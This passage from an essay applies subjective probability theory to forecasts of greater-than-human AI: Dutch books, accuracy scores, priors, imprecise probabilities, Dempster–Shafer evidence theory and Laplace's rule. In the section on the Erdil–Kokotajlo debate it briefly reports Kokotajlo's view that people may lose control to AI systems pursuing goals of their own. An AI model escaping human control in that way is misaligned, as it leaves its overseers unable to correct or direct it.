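Subjectivists do not accept just any set of credences. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that AI will surpass humans by 2030 and 0.6 that it won't. She then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AI surpasses humans by then, and for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so she gets back $1.00 and loses 20 cents whatever happens.

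Gamblers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. A small inconsistency is enough to create one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a bettor whose credences in a claim and its negation are both 0.51. She would pay $1.02 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return exactly $1. If her credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets from her instead. At 0.3 and 0.5, she would sell him both for 80 cents and then owe him a dollar.

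She is safe only if the two credences add up to exactly 1. More generally, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against exactly those people whose credences break the laws of probability. Subjectivists call credences that obey these laws *coherent*.

Philosophers have extended the argument to changes of mind. Recall the forecaster who gave a 20% chance of greater-than-human AI before 2030, and who thought METR's report of faster progress three times as likely if that was going to happen. By her figures, the report had a 28% chance of appearing, and her credence should rise to 43% if it did. Suppose that, before the report, she plans to jump to 60% instead, and a bookmaker knows this. He makes three deals with her, all at prices she considers fair:

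1. He buys a dollar ticket on AI before 2030 from her for 43 cents, on the understanding that they cancel the deal if the report doesn't appear.
2. He sells her a ticket that pays 17 cents if the report appears. At 28%, it costs her just under 5 cents.
3. If the report appears, he sells her a dollar ticket on AI before 2030 for 60 cents, her new price.

If the report appears, the payouts on the two $1 tickets cancel out, leaving her 17 cents down. The small ticket pays her 17 cents, but it cost her 5 cents. If the report doesn't appear, she has still spent the 5 cents. She loses 5 cents either way, and she could have avoided this by planning to follow Bayes' theorem.

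An obvious objection is that she can refuse to bet. Most people never meet such a bookmaker, and a foolish or kind one might take the other side of every deal and give her a sure profit. Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and philosophers still dispute what he meant to prove. His main complaint seems to have been that an incoherent person's choices depend on the wording of the offer.

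Suppose the woman with two credences of 0.6 buys the "not surpassed" ticket for 60 cents. She gains 40 cents if AI doesn't surpass people and loses 60 cents if it does. Selling the "surpassed" ticket for 40 cents would give her the same gains and losses. But she thinks the purchase is fair and would reject the sale, because she values the "surpassed" ticket at 60 cents. Her opinions conflict even if she never gambles, because she judges the same bet to be both fair and unfair.

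### Accuracy instead of money

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that the Dutch book argument and Savage's theorem share a weakness. Both connect beliefs to preferences, and it isn't clear what preferences have to do with whether a belief is reasonable. Someone who refuses all gambling on principle can still have reasonable or unreasonable opinions about tomorrow's weather.

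Joyce tries to reach the same conclusion without relying on bets. He thinks a credence, unlike a full belief, which is either right or wrong, can be more or less accurate. For example, a credence of 0.9 in something true is more accurate than one of 0.6. He argues that a rational person aims for accuracy, and that incoherent credences are always less accurate than they could be.

The simplest illustration uses the Brier score, averaged here over a statement and its denial. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in each scores ½(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.26, whichever is true. Cutting both credences to 0.5 would lower her score to 0.25, making her slightly more accurate in either case. In Joyce's own example, someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.2 does worse in either case than someone with 0.7 and 0.3.

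| Credence that AI surpasses people by 2030 | Credence that it doesn't | Score if it does | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The reason is geometrical. Her two credences can be plotted as a point on a graph. Coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible outcomes. The Brier score is half the squared distance from her point to the end that represents the actual outcome. If her point is off the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends, by Pythagoras' theorem.

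Joyce doesn't want his result to depend on the Brier score, since someone could ask why accuracy should be measured that way. He sets out several conditions that he thinks any reasonable measure of accuracy must meet. He then proves that, under every measure that meets them, for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world.

A critic can still question the conditions. If we measure inaccuracy by plain distance, without squaring, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an average error of 0.5, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so the incoherent woman would not become more accurate by changing her mind. But under this measure, someone who is 70% confident expects an error of 0.42 if she keeps that credence and only 0.30 if she becomes certain, so she would always expect certainty to be more accurate than her own credence. This seems a good reason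 to reject plain distance, though accepting that reason means assuming something about what credences are for.

### What coherence leaves open

These arguments make a good case that people's credences should fit together, but they don't determine what anyone's credence in greater-than-human AI should be. A person who gives it a 1% chance of happening by 2030 and a 99% chance of not happening by then is coherent, and so is a person who reverses those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls coherence a "relatively weak and undemanding principle". The arguments don't even show that everyone must have a number. Joyce describes exact credences as a useful fiction, and says there are many statements for which a rational person needs no definite degree of belief.

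Coherence constrains a person's probabilities more when she has opinions on many connected subjects. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of greater-than-human AI by 2030 and is certain that it would need ten times as much electricity as data centres now use. She must give at least a 50% chance that this much electricity will be available by 2030. If power-station engineers convince her that the chance is only 20%, she has to lower her first figure or give up her certainty about the electricity. Checking for coherence in this way can expose a badly thought-out forecast, but someone can be coherent and still be wrong about everything.

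The *problem of priors* is the lack of any rule for choosing initial degrees of belief. One old suggestion is to spread belief equally over the possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. But the result depends on how we list the possibilities, which the rule doesn't specify. If we list "by 2030" and "not by 2030", then "by 2030" gets 50%. If we list "by 2030", "in the 2030s", "in the 2040s", "later" and "never", it gets 20%.

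The most common subjectivist reply is that the starting point stops mattering once people share enough evidence. A Spanish introduction to de Finetti's essay *Sul significato soggettivo della probabilita* (1931) traces this idea to one of his theorems. The theorem concerns events that a person regards as *exchangeable*, meaning she thinks the order of successes doesn't matter, only their number. De Finetti proved that such a person reasons as if the events had a fixed but unknown frequency, which she gradually learns. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, says this result filled the gap between frequency and degree of belief.

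For example, suppose two people plan to throw a drawing pin repeatedly and note whether it lands point up. One reasons as if she had already seen one throw land point up and one land point down, so her first estimate of the chance of point up is 1/2. The other reasons as if he had seen one up and nineteen down, so his is 1/20. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the difference nearly disappears after they see 400 of 1,000 throws land point up. Her estimate for the next throw is then 401/1,002, or 40.0%, and his is 401/1,020, or 39.3%.

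This depends on conditions that forecasts of AI only partly meet. Neither person can start with a probability of zero, as a convinced follower of Landgrebe and Smith would, because no evidence can change a prior of zero.

They must also agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. One forecaster went from 20% to 43% after reading METR's report. Another who began at 20% might think that AI companies would speed up at this stage whether or not they were about to succeed. He would consider the report equally likely either way and stay at 20%. The two would then disagree, even though they started at the same probability and both followed Bayes' theorem.

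This may be part of what happened when METR published its report. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were reconsidering their timelines because of it and that many sceptics remained.

Finally, there must be enough evidence. Suppose two forecasters start with probabilities of 20% and 2% that greater-than-human AI will arrive before 2030, and agree that each of a series of independent reports is three times as likely if it does as if it doesn't.

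| Reports seen | Forecaster who starts at 20% | Forecaster who starts at 2% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| 1 | 43% | 6% | 37 |
| 2 | 69% | 16% | 54 |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 15 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99.3% | Less than 1 |

The gap triples before it closes, so two people who disagree more after a year of shared news may both be reasoning correctly. Eight *independent* reports are also hard to get, since a second report on the same company's progress would mostly repeat the first. Nor can we treat years like repeated throws of the drawing pin, because 2026 has different chips and budgets from 2016, so the two years aren't exchangeable.

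### A problem for frequencies too

Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that even fire insurers, who can count houses, have a version of the same trouble. He finds the difficulty of choosing a reference class in versions of every major account of probability, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for the frequency reading alone. On the propensity reading, for instance, a coin's tendency to land heads depends on which features of the toss count as part of the set-up. If they include the exact force of the thumb, the tendency may be close to 0 or 1.

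Subjectivists face the problem if they say that a reasonable credence should match known frequencies, because they then have to say which frequencies. A pure subjectivist, who asks only that credences be coherent, avoids it. But Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they don't explain why anyone should use probabilities to guide their actions. Hájek thinks a probability is always conditional on some description of the case, though he admits that people still have to decide which description to rely on.

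*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to medicine. If a doctor can't say which group of patients her patient belongs with, calling her figure a credence doesn't help, because she still has to work out which facts should constrain it. Likewise, calling the odds for AI credences doesn't fully answer the complaint that they are made up.

Probabilities based on plentiful data involve choices of this kind too. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who used a different category could have given her a different figure. Höltgen says that even the odds at roulette depend on what the gambler leaves out. In the 1960s Edward Thorp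 and Claude Shannon built a device that was better than the usual odds at predicting where the ball would land.

If the critic rejects odds for AI only because they depend on a choice of reference class, he must also reject Jolie's 87%. He can fairly say that the choice matters far more for AI than for insurance, and that an insurer can check next year whether she charged enough. The insurer also benefits from having many cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case.

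Höltgen proposes treating a single case as part of a group. He calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, and the events needn't resemble one another. Suppose a woman holds ten tickets, each paying $1 if a particular event happens. The events are unrelated, and one is the arrival of greater-than-human AI by 2030. If her credences add up to 4 and four of the events happen, she collects the $4 she expected, whichever four they are. Her credence about AI is useful to her as one of the ten that together predict her winnings.

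But this works only for events she cares about equally, as Höltgen himself says. It holds for one-dollar tickets. The arrival of greater-than-human AI would matter far more to a government than nearly anything else it forecasts, so good luck with the other nine forecasts would do little to make up for being wrong about this one.

### A disagreement between 20% and 50%

Two forecasters, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, applied this account in November 2026 in a discussion on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). According to Patel's summary, they mainly disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

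They disagree about what Erdil calls a *software-only singularity*. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AI systems use the chips more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better systems. If this loop runs long enough, the company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that this will happen. In the discussion he gave it "10-20%" over the next three years. Patel's summary gives a slightly higher figure for a slightly earlier period.

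Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, though he said it might happen in 2028 or 2029. He also thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot after that. A listener can check whether these opinions fit his overall figure. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that progress will accelerate greatly after automation, and this is the only route to the explosion, then he needs at least a 71% chance of automation in time, because 0.71 × 0.7 is about 0.5.

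A subjectivist would treat their figures as prices for a ticket that pays a dollar if the explosion happens before 2029. If Kokotajlo's probability is exactly 50%, he could buy the ticket from the other for 35 cents, and each would expect to gain 15 cents. Both can decide whether to accept the trade without a record of past intelligence explosions.

The price could still be a poor measure of Kokotajlo's belief. He said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI systems with goals of their own. A dollar might be worth very little to him in that world. If he thinks it would be worth what 10 cents is worth today, he should pay only 5 cents for the ticket, even though he thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. Savage's method has the same problem, because it assumes that a prize is worth as much to the person choosing whether or not the event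 happens.

They could get round this by having Erdil pay first. He would give Kokotajlo 65 cents today, which Kokotajlo could spend while money is still useful, and Kokotajlo would repay a dollar in 2029 if there had been no explosion. Ignoring interest, Kokotajlo expects to repay 50 cents on average and Erdil expects to receive 80, so each again expects to gain 15 cents.

The outcome will be only weak evidence about which of them was the better judge. Kokotajlo gave the explosion a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 20%. If it happens, the result favours Kokotajlo by a *likelihood ratio* of 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, which favours Erdil by 1.6 to 1. The last column below gives the credence of a listener who starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely to be right.

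| Before 2029 | Kokotajlo's probability | Erdil's probability | Likelihood ratio | Listener's credence in Kokotajlo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| No explosion | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 38% |

Someone who initially trusted Kokotajlo's figure five times as much as Erdil's would still trust it about three times as much if 2028 passed without the predicted event. (If Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" means 70%, the ratios become 3.5 and 0.375, and the outcome would be stronger evidence.) This single question is not enough to favour one man by 20 to 1. That would take about 13 independent questions on which they disagreed this much if Kokotajlo's probabilities were right, and about 16 if Erdil's were.

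Their opinions have already moved closer together. In 2025 Patel interviewed Erdil and a colleague under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel had expected a debate, but he and Erdil agreed on much more than he thought they would. They also agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% isn't huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

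Erdil and Kokotajlo could learn more before 2029 if a company automated nearly all its AI research. If the company's progress sped up enormously while its stock of chips stayed the same, Erdil would have a strong reason to raise his 20%, and if it sped up only a little, Kokotajlo would have a strong reason to lower his estimate. Erdil also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions probably won't show whose view is right, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year and presumably expects the same.

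## The case for ranges and plans in place of a single probability

Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are each a single number. Some philosophers and statisticians accept that people can have degrees of belief about things that have never happened, but think such a belief can be a range instead of one exact number. In their view, someone with little evidence about greater-than-human AI may reasonably say "somewhere between 10% and 60%" and decline to narrow it down. Some planners care even less about the exact figure, and ask which preparations would be worth making whatever the probability within that range.

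### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example is a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one marble at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes four bets on the result, all with the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
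|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III, because they know the chances of winning the bets they choose. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. To justify choosing I over II, they must think red more likely than blue. To justify choosing IV over III, they must think "blue or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", which means thinking blue more likely than red, since yellow wins both bets. By Savage's rules, people who make both choices are irrational.

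Their choices make sense if they give blue a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone who compares the bets by their lowest chances of winning will prefer I (1/3 against 0) and IV (2/3 against 1/3).

These choices are fairly weak evidence for ranges, though. Some experiments find the pattern less often than researchers used to think. People may also choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers a bet has rigged it, which is a sensible suspicion outside the laboratory but has nothing to do with ranges.

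Joyce gives a better reason, which concerns evidence rather than choices. A person might be asked about two coins, one that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and another that nobody has tossed and that may be heavily biased. If she has exact credences, she will probably give heads 50% for both, even though she has a lot of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. Joyce distinguishes the *weight* of evidence, which is how much there is, from its *balance*, which is the direction it points. A person who uses ranges can show the difference in weight by giving heads 50% for the first coin and 0 to 100% for the second.

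Defenders of exact numbers answer that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. One more head will hardly change her 50% for the first coin, but it may change her 50% for the second a great deal. This answer is good but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why she might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin.

The statistician Peter Walley gave the theory of ranges its fullest form in a 1991 book and called it *imprecise probability*. In this theory, a person's opinion is a set of probabilities. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences and follow Bayes' theorem. The person holds a definite view only where all the members agree. The committee contains more information than the two ends of a range. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, any member who gives blue 1/2 must give yellow 1/6.

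Exact numbers can also lead to a range. The forecaster who gave machines a 95% chance of surpassing people at each of 20 abilities can conclude only that their chance of surpassing people at all 20 is between 0 and 95%. It can't be higher than the chance for any one ability, and it could be zero, because the twenty 5% chances of failure add up to 100% if no two failures can occur together. To choose a number within the range, she has to assume something about how the abilities are connected.

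### A foolish sequence of bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that people who use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones will make foolish choices. He starts with an example that seems to favour ranges. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would seem silly to give an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% looks more reasonable.

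Now imagine a woman who has this range for rain tomorrow and cares only about money. A bookmaker tells her that he will offer her two bets, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A:** she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one, because Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But her range includes some probabilities at which A is a bad bet and others at which B is. If that makes it reasonable to refuse A, and then reasonable to refuse B, she can reasonably turn down a guaranteed $5.

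Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could act as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range. She would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision that ranges were meant to avoid. She could narrow her range to 60–80% when she refuses Bet A, so that she then accepts Bet B. But refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to take Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has refused Bet A, and those are all she cares about.

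In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted that one rule escapes his argument. Under this rule, she finds the lowest expected value each option could have, given her range, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Bet A alone could be worth as little as −$5 to her (at 80%) and Bet B alone as little as −$7.50 (at 10%), so she would refuse either if it were the only one on offer. But she can look ahead to B when deciding on A. If she takes A, she will then take B, because the two together guarantee her $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and gain nothing. She therefore takes both.

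Strangely, though, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something. We can show this with a puzzle invented by the philosopher Roger White. A friend knows the answer to a yes-or-no question that you know nothing about. He writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads. You hold a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, so it is worth 50 cents.

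He tosses the coin and it lands with "yes" facing up. That side is heads if the true answer is "yes", and your range for that is 0 to 100%, so your range for heads is now 0 to 100% too. Seeing "no" would have had the same effect. The lowest value of your ticket is now zero, and under the rule you would sell it for 40 cents. Before the toss you thought it was worth 50 cents, so you should have been willing to pay up to 10 cents not to look.

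Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They are even willing to defend rules that permit the woman to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a range could correctly describe someone's belief even if nobody had found a good rule for acting on it. People who can't compare two careers also have trouble making a sensible series of choices, but this doesn't prove that one career is better or that the two are exactly equal.

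Elga's bets do show that someone with a range of credences has to consider her choices together, which someone with exact credences doesn't have to do.

### Ranges that never narrow

A range can be so wide that no amount of evidence will narrow it. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder gives the example of a woman who knows nothing about a coin's bias, so her range for the probability of heads is 0 to 100%. After she watches 1,000 tosses, 500 of which land heads, her range is still 0 to 100%.

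The trouble is that although every member of her committee has moved towards 50%, some were so stubborn that they have hardly moved. One member might reason as if he had already seen a million heads and a single tail, and after the 1,000 tosses he would still give heads a probability of 99.95%. However many tosses she watches, some members will be too stubborn to move much.

Joyce accepts this result. He says that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know what the tosses should teach her. Vallinder thinks the problem is much too common to accept. If a person's range must include every opinion her evidence doesn't rule out, it will be 0 to 100% for almost any claim that her evidence doesn't logically prove or refute. She would have the same range for greater-than-human AI by 2060 as by next Tuesday. Vallinder also proves that banning extreme starting points isn't enough. If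 the range starts at 10–90% and the opinions that barely respond to evidence stay in it, it will always include everything between 10% and 90%.

The obvious remedy is to leave the stubborn members out. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that the problem doesn't affect a large class of ranges. He describes opinions about a coin with two numbers, a starting estimate and a number λ that says how many tosses the starting estimate is worth. After *n* tosses:

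new estimate = (*n* × share of heads + λ × starting estimate) ÷ (*n* + λ)

If λ is 10 for every member, 1,000 tosses with 500 heads shrink a range of 0–100% to 49.5–50.5%. If λ is 10,000, the same tosses shrink it only to 4.5–95.5%. She can't learn from the tosses which λ to start with, and Bradley calls the choice arguably a matter of taste. Vallinder concludes that people who use ranges also have to go beyond their evidence, though perhaps less far than people who choose a single number.

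The same holds for AI. The estimates of the two forecasters who started at 2% and 20%, and agreed on how to read each new report, could also be the two ends of one person's range. That range would widen at first and then, with enough independent reports, shrink almost to nothing. If she had started with a range of 0 to 100%, no report would ever narrow it.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Evidence theory*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer founded, represents the evidence for and against an event separately, whereas a range doesn't show how much evidence there is on each side. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends the theory for judging the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. The same method applies to any uncertain event, including the arrival of greater-than-human AI.

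Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You can then answer three questions about the next roll:

- **How strong is the evidence for a star?** You know of one star on six faces, so your *Belief* is 1/6. The word here means the weight of evidence for a statement, whatever anybody happens to think.
- **How far could a star still be possible?** Two faces are certainly blank and the other four may all have stars, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. This is what remains after subtracting the weight of evidence against.
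- **What is the probability of a star?** One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

The three answers differ because you haven't seen all six faces of the die. If you had, the answers would be the same, even though you still couldn't predict how the die would land.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a *triplet*, made up of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to 1. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die. (This can go badly wrong. An expert with weak evidence for something and none against might have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], and the formula would turn it into a probability of 100%.)

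Triplets can show what a disagreement is about. Suppose one person gives greater-than-human AI before 2029 a 20% chance and has the triplet [0.1, 0.4, 0.5], while another gives it 50% and has [0.1, 0.1, 0.8]. Both give the evidence for it a weight of 0.1, and they differ only over the evidence against it. Lohn shows that the same could be true of two groups whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of 250, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle whether it was. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

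The answers can make a large difference when somebody combines the opinions of several experts. Take one expert with the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] and another with [0, 0.6, 0.4]. Dempster's rule treats them like two witnesses in court who may or may not be reliable. The first has a 20% chance of having good evidence that the event will happen, and otherwise tells us nothing. The second has a 60% chance of having good evidence that it won't. Multiplying these gives four cases:

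| | Second expert has evidence against (0.6) | Second expert tells us nothing (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert has evidence for (0.2)** | Conflict: 0.12 | For: 0.08 |
| **First expert tells us nothing (0.8)** | Against: 0.48 | Ignorance: 0.32 |

The witnesses can't both be reliable, so the rule discards the 0.12 and divides each of the other numbers by 0.88 so that they add up to 1 again. This gives about [0.09, 0.55, 0.36], or a Belief of 9% and a Plausibility of 45%. Yager's rule, another popular method, counts the 0.12 as ignorance instead. It gives [0.08, 0.48, 0.44], or a Belief of 8% and a Plausibility of 52%.

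The two rules nearly agree here, but Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts conflict sharply. Suppose one expert gives a 99% chance that greater-than-human AI will arrive before 2030 and a 1% chance that it will arrive after 2100. A second gives a 99% chance that it will arrive between 2030 and 2100, and also a 1% chance that it will arrive after 2100. The only period to which both give any weight is after 2100, and their combined weight there is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict, which makes arrival after 2100 certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would put nearly all the weight on ignorance, which seems much more sensible. Lohn admits that these methods can have paradoxical results, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who made the problem famous with a similar example.

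Both rules also require the experts' evidence to be independent. Two experts who each have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] have a combined Belief of 36%. This is reasonable if they made separate discoveries, but not if they both read only METR's report on Anthropic. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging, which would give 20%.

What an expert means by the rest of her probability matters just as much. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but about 4% if they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Someone who asked each expert for only a single number wouldn't know which result to use.

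Lohn doesn't claim that these figures are more accurate than probabilities. Experts still have to invent them, and they have had less practice doing so. It is also harder to hold forecasters accountable for a range. A forecaster who says "20%" gets a Brier score when the outcome is known, but one who says that Belief is 0 and Plausibility is 100% can never be wrong.

### When the exact number matters

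Some decisions don't depend on the exact odds. A precaution is worth taking if the loss it would avert, multiplied by the probability *p* that the loss would otherwise happen, is greater than its cost. In other words, it is worth taking whenever:

*p* > cost ÷ loss averted

A hypothetical city can spend $2 million now on plans for retraining its workers. The plans will save it $100 million if greater-than-human AI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of arrival by then is above 2% (2 ÷ 100). An official who puts the odds at 5% expects to save $5 million on average, and one who puts them at 50% expects to save $50 million. Both should spend the $2 million, so they don't need to agree on the odds first.

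An official whose range is 1% to 50% has a harder decision, because she expects the plans to save between $1 million and $50 million, which could be less or more than their $2 million cost. If she follows the rule that Elga's argument didn't defeat, she will make the plans, because the worst expected result of making them is a loss of $2 million and the worst expected result of doing nothing is a loss of $50 million. If she spends public money only when every member of her committee agrees, she won't make them. She can't choose between these rules from her range alone. But she only needs evidence on whether the odds are above 2%, which is a much easier question than what the odds are.

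The officials disagree again if the precautions are more expensive. If the plans cost $30 million, the threshold rises to 30%, so the official whose estimate is 5% should reject them and the one whose estimate is 50% should accept. Similarly, if Erdil and Kokotajlo agree about the cost and benefits of a precaution against an intelligence explosion, they should agree on whether to take it when its threshold is below 20%. This may be why both think society needs a plan. They have a practical reason to argue about the odds only if the threshold is between 20% and 50%.

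The formula also leaves out who bears the burden of a precaution. A government may still owe those people a justification even if the precaution passes the test.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, advise governments to use AGI forecasts mainly as scenarios, and to plan for those that are plausible, serious and hard to handle without preparation. A government could plan for AGI in 2030 and for AGI in 2050 without deciding which is more likely.

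Some preparations are useful in both scenarios, such as hiring people who understand AI and building the capacity to test new systems. Others make sense only if advanced AI arrives within a certain period. A government that waits to see which jobs disappear before it helps workers is assuming that change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments state such assumptions openly and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Their two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves and substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind their later dates.

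The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do in tests, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to measured changes in jobs and wages.

A trigger of this kind prompts a review, not an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagreed about what each one meant, and Sarma and colleagues expect similar disagreement about future thresholds.

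Planning with scenarios reduces the need for exact odds but doesn't remove it. Nobody can prepare for everything, so planners must still judge which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on. Sarma and colleagues point out that planners could justify almost any amount of spending by arguing that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can protect large AI companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursue as a result.

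The larger problem is time. Some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then. Better unemployment insurance and retraining, for instance, take years of legislation and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to start immediately and to prioritize measures they can carry out quickly.

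A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. If a retraining system takes five years to build and the trigger comes two years before the jobs disappear, the government needs to start three years before the trigger. It then has to decide using today's odds, however rough they are.

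## Whether any past cases bear on the odds

A government that has to act on today's odds needs a starting figure. Past failures to build human-level AI are evidence it can use, though the critics think history can't supply a figure because nobody has ever built greater-than-human AI. By the usual account, AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 researchers will have gone 70 years without building a machine that can do whatever people can do. A sceptic can count those years of failure without trusting any forecaster.

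### Seventy years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same each day but unknown, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if she adds two imaginary days to her record, one with a sunrise and one without.

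The same rule works for a run of failures. After 70 failed years of AI research, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. For the 74 years to 2100 it is 74/145, or about 51%. A sceptic who uses only the record of failure, and treats it in the simplest way, ends up with even odds this century.

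Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this calculation for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and rejected the result as too high. His threshold is a program, or set of programs, that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. This requires slightly less ability than greater-than-human AI but adds a limit on price.

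He objects that Laplace's rule starts from absurd odds. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

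The choice of unit hardly matters any more, because 70 years of failure outweigh the starting assumption. Counting in months gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten years, and counting in two-year periods gives 12.2%. But Laplace's rule also gives practically the same answer for anything that people have been trying and failing to do since 1956. If inventors had spent those 70 years on a perpetual-motion machine, the rule would give them a 51% chance of success by 2100, although such a machine is physically impossible. To tell that project apart from building a greater-than-human intelligence, a forecaster needs some knowledge of what each one involves.

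### Starting from lower odds

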